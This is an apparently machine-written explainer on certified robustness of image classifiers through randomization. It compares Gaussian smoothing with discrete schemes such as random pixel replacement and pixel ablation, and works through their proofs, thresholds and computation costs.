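# Discrete randomization against adversarial examples, compared with continuous noise

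## What does it mean to defend a classifier with randomness, and when is the randomness discrete?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures but can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car register a yield sign. Other changes are so faint that a person cannot tell the altered picture from the original.

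Some defences randomize a classifier's input or computation, so the attacker no longer faces a single fixed function. Most of this work uses continuous noise injection, which adds random numbers from a continuous distribution, usually the Gaussian (bell curve), to the input or to the network's internal values. Discrete randomization draws from a finite set of outcomes instead. For example, the defender may replace pixels with random values from a fixed grid, hide a random subset of pixels, round the input using a randomly chosen threshold, or pick one of several models at random.

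### Measuring the size of a change

An image can be written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the attacker's change as a second list of the same length. Researchers measure the size of the change in four ways. The ℓ0 size is the number of altered entries, and the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change.

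Suppose the attacker raises one entry by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest unchanged. The ℓ0 size is 2, the ℓ1 size is 0.7, the ℓ2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.4. Here is that change compared with two others, all made to a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 entries.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry up by 0.3, another down by 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
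| One entry from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every entry by 1/255, one brightness level | 150,528 | 590 | 1.52 | 0.004 |

The change in the bottom row is the hardest to see but has by far the largest ℓ0 and ℓ1 sizes. Each norm therefore describes a different attacker. Lecuyer and colleagues connect a small ℓ0 size with the sticker, which alters a few entries by any amount, and a small ℓ∞ size with something like a shift in lighting, which alters many entries a little. (They also note that ℓ0 is technically not a norm, because doubling a change does not double the count.) Researchers using ℓ0 sometimes count pixels and sometimes entries, and for colour images the counts can differ by a factor of three.

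Tiny changes to an input can do damage because their effects add up. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the calculation for a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the input's entries. An attacker who may move every entry by ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,528 entries, a weight of 0.01 on each and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 5.9, although each entry contributes less than 0.00004.

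None of the four measures matches human judgement of similarity. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, states that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly. For example, a slight rotation of a picture looks harmless but produces a large distance under all four measures.

### Tests by attack, and proofs

The way to judge a defence that takes less computation is to attack it. The tester starts from a correctly classified picture and searches its neighbourhood for a change that flips the label. The standard search is projected gradient descent, in which the tester repeatedly moves the picture in the direction that raises the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted neighbourhood. The defence's empirical robustness is the share of test pictures that it still classifies correctly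 after the attack.

When one attack fails to find an adversarial example, another might still succeed, as *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) points out. For example, researchers proposed defensive distillation as a robust way to train networks, and others soon broke it. An attack result is therefore worth much only if the attack is adaptive, meaning that it was designed with full knowledge of the defence, including its randomness. Even then, the accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

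The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no change up to some size, called the certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size, and it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary between two classes has an exact formula, which deep networks lack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (internal values). Conservative methods, which sometimes decline to certify an image that is safe, had scaled further but not to ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of them compute the range of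 possible values at each layer, so they need more computation for larger networks and depend on the architecture. Certificates based on randomness need only the network's outputs on random inputs.

A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that it does not establish that the current label is right or that nobody has already tampered with the input, so an adversarial example can itself be certified. In their extreme case, a classifier returns the same class for every input with a constant probability of 0.75, so every image gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. They add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns how much of the area around an input to skip when searching for adversarial examples. Certified accuracy avoids the problem of certified wrong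 labels because it counts only test images that the classifier labels correctly, but a system in use has no correct labels to check against.

### One draw or a vote

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomized classifier as a map from each input to a probability distribution over labels. Under this definition, an ordinary classifier is the special case that puts all the probability on one label. The user gets an answer by drawing once from the distribution, so the same input can receive different labels on different runs.

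A smoothed classifier combines an ordinary network, called the base classifier, with a way of randomizing its input. It returns the class that the base classifier gives most often over many random draws. If the exact probability of each class under this randomization were known, the smoothed classifier's answer would be deterministic.

Suppose the base classifier labels an unperturbed image correctly in 70 per cent of random draws. The randomized classifier then errs on 30 per cent of runs, and a user who submits the image five times has an 83 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. The smoothed classifier is right every time because it returns the majority label. If an attacker lowers the correct share to 45 per cent and the other 55 per cent of draws all give the same wrong label, the randomized classifier is still right on 45 per cent of runs, but the smoothed classifier is always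 wrong because the wrong label now has the majority.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) observes that a randomized classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples, because an input may fool it under one draw and not under the next. An attack's success therefore becomes a rate over draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyses a deterministic version of such a classifier, which draws several random settings once, freezes them, and always returns the majority label over that set. With enough frozen settings, its robustness stays close to that of the randomized classifier.

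### Gaussian smoothing, the yardstick

The best-known smoothed classifier uses Gaussian noise, and every discrete scheme has to stand comparison with it. The defender adds to each entry of the picture an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, runs the base classifier on the noisy copy, and repeats. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier returns the most common class on such a copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

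r = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The theorem holds for any base classifier, because nearby pictures have heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the vote cannot change abruptly between them.

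With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A perturbation of that size could change one entry by 163 of its 255 levels, or a hundred entries by 16 levels each.

Increasing σ does not always increase the radius. If σ doubles to 1 and the extra noise lowers pA to 0.7 and raises pB to 0.3, the radius falls to 0.52. The noise also reduces accuracy.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

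1. Draw 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw n = 100,000 fresh copies and count how many of them the base classifier assigns to the candidate. Fresh draws matter, because a class picked for doing well on one batch would look too good on that same batch.
3. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound on pA, using the Clopper–Pearson method for counts. With a permitted error rate of α = 0.001, the true probability lies above the bound with confidence 0.999.
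4. If the bound exceeds one half, set pB to one minus the bound, which reduces the formula to r = σ Φ⁻¹(pA), and return the candidate with that radius. Otherwise abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897, and sampling reduces the radius at σ = 0.5 only from 0.64 to 0.63. The procedure may still return a radius that is too large, with probability at most one in a thousand.

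Step 4 simplifies by setting pB to one minus pA, which treats all rival classes as one, so a candidate with less than half the votes gets no certificate. The two-class formula can still give one. With pA = 0.45 and the strongest rival at 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the two-class formula is awkward in practice because it needs valid bounds on several classes at once, and the safe correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of classes, a thousand on ImageNet. They pool the unlikely classes into a few groups, so that the division is by a much smaller number.

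Predicting a label takes much less computation than also certifying a radius. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 noisy copies, against 110 seconds for a certificate. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12 per cent of images when it used 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this, since a change slightly smaller than the true radius may bring the vote close enough to a tie to force an abstention without changing the winner.

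### The ceiling that sampling sets

Suppose the base classifier is perfect and all n noisy copies get the same label. The true pA may be 1, which would make the radius infinite, but n agreeing draws cannot prove that. The best lower bound they support is α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5 that is 1.9, whatever the network. The same formula gives the ceiling for other sample sizes:

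| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certifiable ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

At the bottom of the table, taking ten times as many samples raises the maximum certified radius by roughly half a σ. Cohen and colleagues say a 4σ radius takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives a number closer to 220,000. The maximum is visible in their plots of certified accuracy against radius, where each curve declines gradually and then drops straight to zero.

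The standard procedure still takes about 110 seconds an image. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes inferring the radius through a surrogate estimator, puts it at over 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 images of ImageNet's evaluation set. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximation for how much radius a defender loses, on average, by drawing fewer samples. Reducing the computation matters most for large networks, where each sample requires a full run of the model.

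### From privacy to a tight bound

The idea of using noise to prove robustness came from differential privacy, a theory about protecting the privacy of people in a database. A randomized computation is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if changing one row of the database changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor e^ε, plus δ. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the rows. If the classifier's scores are private in this sense, a small change to the picture cannot change their averages much.

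PixelDP, the defence by Lecuyer and colleagues, adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to the input or to an early layer. Any computation on a private output remains private, so the rest of the network needs no analysis. A prediction is certified if the top class's average score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, plus a term for δ. The factor is e^(2ε) because the attacker can shrink the top score by a factor of e^ε and raise the runner-up's by the same factor. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the top score must be more than about 2.7 times the runner-up's. Lecuyer and colleagues used PixelDP to certify Google's Inception network on ImageNet, a scale that earlier certified defences had not reached.

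The bounds from the privacy inequalities were loose, so the classifier was always more robust than they could show. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) tightened them by comparing the two distributions of noisy copies with the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For Gaussian noise, the divergence depends only on the ratio between the ℓ2 size of the change and σ. The formula of Cohen and colleagues, who closed the remaining gap in 2019, depends on the same ratio. Their radius is the largest that can be certified from pA and pB alone, because for any change beyond it, some base classifier has exactly those probabilities and a smoothed answer that flips.

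Improving on the bound therefore requires more information about the base classifier or a different kind of noise. Lee and colleagues took the second approach and derived certificates for general noise distributions. For noise distributed uniformly between −γ and γ, and a top-class probability p, the ℓ1 radius is γ(2p − 1), or 0.8 when γ = 1 and p = 0.9. Their method does not require continuous noise.

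### Discrete schemes

Gaussian smoothing is poorly suited to the attacker with the sticker. Changing k entries from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 size of √k, so the radius of 0.64 from the worked example does not cover a change to even one entry, and the ceiling of 1.9 at σ = 0.5 covers changes to three. An attacker who may rewrite a few pixels completely calls for a defence that does not depend on how much each pixel changes, such as drawing a fresh value from the pixel grid or hiding the pixel.

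If the random draw has only a few hundred possible results, the defender can run the base classifier on all of them and count the votes exactly instead of sampling. This is called derandomization, and it removes both the failure probability and the ceiling that come with sampling. Some finite sets are too large for this. For example, a 224 × 224 colour image with 256 levels per entry has 256 to the power 150,528 possible randomized versions.

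The schemes in the literature fall into four families.

| Family | Random draw | Finite set | Norm it suits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing or hiding pixels | A new value for each pixel, or which pixels stay visible | Grid of pixel values; subsets of pixels | ℓ0 | Yes, by sampling |
| Random rounding (splitting noise) | The point at which to cut a pixel's range | Possible cut points | ℓ1 | Yes, and exact when derandomized |
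| Noise on a grid | Noise rounded to pixel levels, or drawn from them | Pixel levels | Usually ℓ2 | Yes for rounded Gaussian noise; grid noise needs its own proof |
| Choice among transformations or models | Which one to apply | A short list | None in particular | Usually none; tested by attack |

Lee and colleagues give the basic replacement scheme, in which each entry keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise takes one of the other grid values, all equally likely. With 256 levels and a keeping probability of 0.2, each of the other levels has a probability of about 0.3 per cent. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) instead hide pixels, which is called ablation, and classify from those that remain.

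Splitting noise is a borderline case between continuous and discrete randomization. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) draws a cut point uniformly from an interval and replaces the pixel's value with the centre of whichever part it falls in. With a cut at 0.4, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.7. The scheme belongs with the discrete ones because its guarantee requires only that each pixel's cut be uniform. The defender can therefore make the cuts of different pixels depend on each other, which leaves few enough joint outcomes to run the classifier on all of them.

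The Gaussian theorem holds for any base classifier, so a defender using rounded noise can treat the rounding step as part of the network and keep the radius unchanged. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) is an early defence that combines noise with rounding. The same argument does not apply to noise drawn directly from a grid, although discrete distributions were also used early on. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) lists the multinomial, which is discrete, beside the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions in earlier noise defences.

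Random choice among models differs from the other kinds of randomization because it usually involves a single draw and no vote. A randomized ensemble is a finite set of classifiers from which the defender draws one at random for each input. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) use game theory to argue that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one does better. They tested on images with adaptive attacks, not certificates, so their accuracy figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracies are lower bounds.

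## How does randomly replacing pixel values give a guarantee?

In the replacement scheme of Lee and colleagues, each entry takes one of K + 1 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, so K is 255 for ordinary photographs and 1 for pure black and white. The randomization treats every entry separately. It keeps the old value with probability α and switches to each of the K other values with probability β = (1 − α)/K. (This α has no connection with the permitted error rate in the sampling procedure.)

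Gaussian noise usually moves a grey level of 10 to a nearby level, whereas random replacement is as likely to change it to 250 as to 11. An attacker therefore gains exactly as much by shifting an entry by one level as by 200, and only the number of entries changed can affect the guarantee.

Suppose the base classifier returns class y on a share p of the randomized copies of a clean image x. The defender wants to determine whether y still wins the vote on the attacked image x̄, using no information about the network except p.

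### The worst classifier with the same vote

The proof covers every classifier that returns y with probability p on randomized copies of x. Let ρ(p) be the lowest probability with which any of them returns y on randomized copies of x̄. The real network is one of these classifiers, so it returns y on copies of x̄ with probability at least ρ(p). If ρ(p) exceeds one half for every x̄ the attacker can produce, y remains the most likely class.

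A classifier on a finite grid is a list with one label for every possible image, so the defender cannot search through them all. The likelihood ratio makes the search manageable. For any image z that the randomization might produce, it is

η(z) = Pr(x becomes z) / Pr(x̄ becomes z).

A high ratio means z is much more likely to have come from the clean image than from the attacked one. Lee and colleagues group all images with the same ratio into one region. The proof then takes two steps.

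1. Within a region, only the share of images labelled y matters. Swap the labels there for a biased coin that returns y with the region's average probability. The vote on x stays the same by construction. The vote on x̄ stays the same too, because a constant ratio means that both images spread their probability across the region in the same proportions. A classifier therefore reduces to one number between 0 and 1 for each region.
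2. The worst classifier fills the regions greedily. It has to collect a total of p from the clean image's probability, and a slice of size s taken from a region with ratio η adds s/η to the attacked vote. The cheapest slices, from the attacker's point of view, have the highest ratio. The worst classifier therefore returns y on the whole region with the highest ratio, then on the next, and so on until the total reaches p, with a coin for the last region if only part of it fits. Any other filling moves some probability from a higher ratio to a lower one, which can only raise the attacked vote.

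The worst classifier follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the most powerful statistical test between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that a copy came from x and that it came from x̄. Among classifiers that return y on a share p of the copies of x, the worst is the one that best detects copies of x̄.

### One black-or-white pixel

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. Each pixel is either black or white, and the randomization keeps its value with probability 0.8 and flips it with probability 0.2. The attacker flips one pixel before the randomization. The possible outputs fall into two regions.

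| The altered pixel, after randomization | Probability from x | Probability from x̄ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the clean value | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Shows the attacker's value | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |

If p = 0.9, the worst classifier returns y on all of the first region, which uses 0.8 of p and adds 0.2 to the attacked vote. The remaining 0.1 comes from the second region, where it is multiplied by four and adds 0.4. The attacked vote is therefore at least 0.6, so y still wins. If p = 0.85, the lower bound is 0.2 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.4, which is too low to prove that y wins.

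Solving 0.2 + 4(p − 0.8) = 0.5 gives a threshold of p = 0.875. When p is above 0.875, no change to a single pixel can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The defender estimates p by sampling and can use a lower confidence bound in place of p, because ρ(p) increases with p. In the earlier example of 90,000 matching votes out of 100,000, the lower bound is 0.897, which is above the threshold.

Only the pixels the attacker changed affect this calculation. An unchanged pixel has the same distribution in copies of x and copies of x̄, so its probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels.

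### Only the number of altered entries matters

Lee and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show that the defender doesn't need a separate calculation for every choice of altered entries and new values. The randomization acts on each entry independently and in the same way, so reordering the entries doesn't affect the calculation. It also treats all values alike, apart from whether two of them are equal, so relabelling the values of an entry doesn't affect it either. Reordering and relabelling can therefore turn any pair of images that differ in exactly r entries into one standard pair, an image of all zeros and the same image with its first r entries set to 1. So for each r, a single function ρ works for every image and every attack that changes r entries.

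Suppose an attack alters two black-or-white pixels, and the randomization keeps each pixel's value with probability α = 0.8 and flips it otherwise. Both pixels show their clean values with probability 0.64 from x and 0.04 from x̄. Exactly one does with probability 0.32 from either image, and neither does with probability 0.04 from x and 0.64 from x̄. The first two cases together give a clean vote of 0.96 but an attacked vote of only 0.36. Raising the attacked vote to 0.5 takes another 0.14 from the last case, which is a sixteenth as likely from x as from x̄. This adds 0.14/16 to the clean vote, so the threshold is 0.96 + 0.14/16, or about 0.969.

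Because ρ increases strictly with p, each r has exactly one threshold. The defender computes the thresholds in advance and certifies an image by looking up the largest r whose threshold is below the estimated p. The lemma gives the following values.

| Altered entries | Two values, α = 0.8 | 256 values, α = 0.5 | 256 values, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.9990 | 0.854 |
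| 3 | 0.992 | 0.99999 | 0.979 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.999997 | 0.995 |

As with Gaussian noise, the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the best lower bound on p is 0.99993, so with 256 values and α = 0.5 no image can be certified for more than two changed entries. Lowering α to 0.2 lowers the thresholds, but it also lowers p, because the network has to recognize an image in which four out of five entries are random. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues found that a high α certifies more images at small radii and a low α certifies more at large radii.

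Because the thresholds for three and four altered pixels in the two-valued column are nearly equal, certified accuracy falls little between them. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits that Lee and colleagues reduced to black and white, their network with α = 0.8 had a certified accuracy of 92.1 per cent at one altered pixel, 77.4 at two, 53.9 at three and 52.4 at four.

For colour images, r counts entries, not whole pixels. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that a certificate for three entries covers one pixel. A radius of seven entries covers two pixels.

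### Four days of arithmetic

At first, the thresholds took a lot of computation to find. Lee and colleagues grouped the possible images z by u, the number of entries where z differs from x, and v, the number where it differs from x̄. If an image has d entries, every z in a group has probability α^(d−u) β^u when the randomization starts from x and α^(d−v) β^v when it starts from x̄. The defender therefore only needs the number of images in each group, which a combinatorial formula gives.

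This grouping has up to (d + 1)² regions, or about 23 billion for ImageNet's 150,528 entries. When r is small, most of the regions are empty because u and v can differ by at most r, but about 450,000 remain even for a single altered entry. The work of counting the images in all the regions grows with the cube of d.

A second difficulty is that some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. With α = 0.2, the probability that no value in a full ImageNet picture is replaced is 0.2 to the power 150,528, which is less than 10 to the power −105,000. The smallest positive number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can represent is about 10 to the power −324. The usual remedy is to add logarithms, but this introduces rounding errors that nobody has bounded, so a threshold computed this way cannot support a guarantee.

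Lee and colleagues used exact whole numbers instead. If α is a whole percentage, multiplying every probability by 100K clears the fractions. For α = 0.2 and K = 255, keeping a value has weight 5,100 and changing it to any one of the other 255 values has weight 80, out of a total of 25,500 per entry. The algorithm adds up these integer weights until the attacked vote reaches half of the total. For the whole image, that total has more than 663,000 digits. A binary search replaces the one remaining division. They round the final threshold up at the twentieth decimal place, which is safe because a threshold that is slightly too high can only prevent certification.

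The computation took about four days for each combination of α and r at ImageNet's size, compared with less than a second at MNIST's. The defender needs to run it only once per combination, because the same thresholds hold for any network and any image with the same number of entries. Different combinations can run in parallel.

### From four days to milliseconds

The choice of regions was what made the computation heavy. Entries the attacker leaves unchanged cancel in the ratio, so they don't need to be counted. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) count only the r altered entries. After randomization, each of these has its clean value, the attacker's value or some other value. The ratio is α/β raised to the number of entries with the clean value minus the number with the attacker's value. This difference runs from −r to r, so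 there are 2r + 1 regions whatever the size of the image. If pixels can take only two values, r + 1 regions are enough.

The threshold of 0.697 in the table follows from a short calculation. For one altered entry with 256 values and α = 0.2, randomization produces the clean value with probability 0.2 from x and 0.003 from x̄, and a value other than the clean or altered one with probability 0.797 from either. Outcomes with the clean value contribute 0.003 to the attacked vote. The other 0.497 needed to reach 0.5 comes from outcomes with a third value, which are equally likely from x and x̄, so the threshold is 0.2 + 0.497 = 0.697.

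On ImageNet, Bojchevski and colleagues reproduced the certificates of Lee and colleagues in 2.5 milliseconds. An earlier fast method, based on general measures of the distance between distributions, took 28 milliseconds and gave weaker guarantees. Its certified accuracy at one altered entry was 36 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the reproduced certificates. Neither time includes running the network on 100,000 randomized copies, which the defender must still do for every image. Bojchevski and colleagues list this computation among the limitations of their method.

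Bojchevski and colleagues' second change is for data that consist mostly of zeros, such as a graph in which a one marks a link and a zero marks its absence. Their citation graph has 2,810 papers, with about six links each on average. Flipping every entry with a probability of only 0.01 would add about 28 random links per paper and destroy the graph's structure. They therefore flip zeros and ones at different rates, and certify separately against an attacker who adds ones and an attacker who deletes them.

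Flipping zeros and ones at different rates helps a lot on sparse data. Randomizing the words recorded for each paper with a single flip rate of 0.1 gave an average certified radius of 2.03 changes for both additions and deletions. Flipping zeros at 0.01 and ones at 0.6 raised this to 3.38 additions and 9.99 deletions. The benefit is smaller for images. On black-and-white MNIST, lowering the rate for zeros from 0.2 to 0.1 clearly increased the number of images certified against deletions and left the number certified against additions about the same.

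### More than two classes

The condition ρ(p) > ½ treats all other classes as one, as the simplified Gaussian formula does. Bojchevski and colleagues also derive a certificate that uses the runner-up's probability. They fill the regions for the top class from the highest ratio down, as before, and for the runner-up from the lowest ratio up, which gives the most votes the runner-up could get under attack. The image is safe if the top class's total is still larger.

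In the earlier example of a single black-or-white pixel with α = 0.8, suppose the top class has p = 0.85, the strongest rival has 0.05, and weaker rivals share the rest. After the attack, the top class keeps at least 0.4 of the vote. This fails the two-class test, which requires more than half, but the strongest rival can reach at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so the predicted class cannot change.

As with Gaussian noise, the guarantee requires a lower confidence bound on the top class's probability. Bojchevski and colleagues found that the multi-class certificate did better at small radii and the two-class version did better at large ones. On their citation graph, the multi-class version certified 1.2 percentage points more of the test papers, averaged over the radii.

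Jia and colleagues extended the argument to classifiers that return the k most likely labels, such as a search service that lists three guesses. They hid pixels instead of replacing them, but also used the Neyman–Pearson lemma. To push the correct label out of the top three, an attacker must raise three other labels above it, and all three can only gain from the same altered votes. The proof therefore has to bound these labels jointly, because bounding each one separately would count the same votes three times.

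### What "tight" means

Lee and colleagues call their certificate tight. As with the Gaussian radius, this means that with two classes nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because some classifier with the same p fails beyond the certified radius. Jia and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their scheme. It is exact for k = 1 but leaves a gap of one pixel for larger k, because a finite set may have no region with exactly the probability that the proof needs.

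The real network may still classify correctly just beyond the certified radius. The classifier that would fail there behaves in a way we would not expect from a network trained to read digits. In the one-pixel example with p = 0.875, it ignores every pixel except the one the attacker altered. It returns y whenever that pixel shows its clean value, and in 37.5 per cent of other cases.

Lee and colleagues measured the difference between actual and certified robustness on MNIST. Each image has 784 pixels, so there are 307,720 ways to flip one or two of them, few enough to try them all. The smoothed network withstood every one-pixel change on 95.4 per cent of test images, while its certified accuracy was 92.1 per cent. For two pixels the figures were 92.6 and 77.4 per cent, so about 15 per cent of test images were safe against every two-pixel attack but had no certificate. Exhaustive search soon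 becomes impractical, since three pixels already allow about 80 million changes per image.

### Using what is known about the classifier

To prove more, the defender has to rule out some of the odd classifiers. Lee and colleagues give two examples, the first of which compares their scheme with Gaussian noise on black-and-white images. Adding Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.59 and then rounding each pixel to the nearer of black and white is the same as flipping it with probability 0.2. The Gaussian theorem still applies to the rounded copies, but it requires p above 0.954 to certify a one-pixel change, whereas the discrete calculation requires 0.875. The Gaussian threshold is higher because its proof has to allow for classifiers that read the unrounded values, which the discrete proof excludes. For the same network on MNIST, the average certified radius was 3.46 pixels with the discrete certificate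 and 1.80 with the Gaussian one.

The second example is the decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on single entries. Lee and colleagues consider only two-valued inputs, two classes, and trees that test each entry at most once. Each test sends a randomized copy down the same branch as the original input with probability α, and down the other branch with probability 1 − α. The defender can therefore compute p exactly, from the leaves up to the root, without sampling.

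Altering an entry affects the tree only by swapping the two branch probabilities at the one test that uses it. Dynamic programming can therefore find the worst attack by building the answer for a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. For each test and each number of changes the attacker may make at or below it, the algorithm records the lowest vote the attacker can achieve. It tries every way to divide the changes between the two branches, with and without using one on the test itself. The value at the root is the exact worst case, so the certificate fails only where an attack exists.

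A tree with a single test shows the effect. Suppose α is 0.8, the leaf on the correct side returns y with probability 0.9, and the other leaf returns y with probability 0.6. The tree then returns y with probability p = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. After one altered pixel, the general lemma guarantees only 0.2 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.36, which is too little for a certificate. The tree's actual probability of returning y after the attack is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, so the prediction is still y.

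Lee and colleagues tested such trees on Bace, a set of molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features that record which chemical substructures are present. With an ordinary tree, changing one feature was always enough to push the predicted probability to 0 or 1, whichever was wrong. The smoothed tree was consistently more robust. The exact worst-case probabilities differed from the lemma's bounds by an average of 0.358 for one altered feature and 0.402 for two, which are large differences on a scale from 0 to 1. But the method requires that the tree never test a feature twice, and a deep network reuses every pixel many times.

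## What changes when pixels are hidden instead of replaced?

In the replacement scheme, the network's input doesn't indicate which values are true and which are random. Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation avoids this problem by hiding pixels instead. For each copy of the image, the defender picks k of its d pixels at random, gives the base classifier only those, and marks the rest as missing. The answer is the most frequent label over many copies, as before.

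A pixel here includes all three of its colour values, so a 224 × 224 photograph has d = 50,176 pixels.

### The chance of showing an altered pixel

Suppose the attacker alters r pixels. If a random choice of k pixels happens to miss all of them, the copy made from the attacked image is identical to the copy made from the clean one, and the base classifier gives both the same label. The attacker can only influence copies that show at least one altered pixel. Their share is

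Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The denominator counts all possible choices and the numerator counts those that miss every altered pixel.

The attack can therefore raise or lower the probability of any class by at most Δ. If class y has probability p on the clean image, it has at least p − Δ on the attacked one, so it keeps its majority whenever p is above 0.5 + Δ.

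With k = 1,000 and r = 16 on a 224 × 224 photograph, the fraction in the formula is a product of 16 factors, 49,176/50,176 × 49,175/50,175 and so on, each about 0.98. The product is about 0.725, so Δ is about 0.275 and y needs more than 0.775 of the votes, compared with 0.52 for one altered pixel. Δ is 0.496 at 34 altered pixels and passes one half at 35, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify 35 altered pixels. The largest certifiable radius is set by k, and extra samples hardly help, whereas with Gaussian noise it is set by the number of samples.

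Apart from rounding, p − Δ is the best bound that follows from p alone. In the likelihood-ratio proof of the previous section, ablation produces three regions: copies that only the clean image can produce, copies that both images can produce, and copies that only the attacked image can produce. The worst classifier returns y on all of the clean-only copies, which have a total probability of Δ, and on just enough of the shared ones to reach p. It then returns y with probability p − Δ on copies of the attacked image.

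### How to write "missing"

Levine and Feizi double the number of channels to distinguish missing pixels from black ones. They encode a grey level s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so white is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and mid-grey is (0.5, 0.5). A missing pixel is (0, 0), which cannot be a real shade because the two values for a real shade always add up to 1. Colour images get six channels instead of three.

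The guarantee holds for any fixed marker, because it requires only that the marker not depend on the pixel it covers. The choice of marker could affect the base classifier's accuracy, but a simpler marker did almost as well. When Levine and Feizi filled the hidden pixels with the average grey of the training images, the median certified radius on MNIST fell from 8 pixels to 7. They explain that few real pixels have exactly the average value, so the network can still distinguish the hidden ones.

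### Nearly the same threshold, more information

A hidden pixel has no effect on the copy, whatever value the attacker gave it. A replaced entry still looks like data, and it depends slightly on the original value because the scheme of Lee and colleagues always switches to a different one. Even so, hiding gives a weaker certificate, since its thresholds are slightly higher for the same share of surviving entries. The comparison below treats each entry of a large colour image as a separate pixel.

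| Altered entries | Vote needed, replacing 80 per cent | Vote needed, hiding 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.995 | Impossible |

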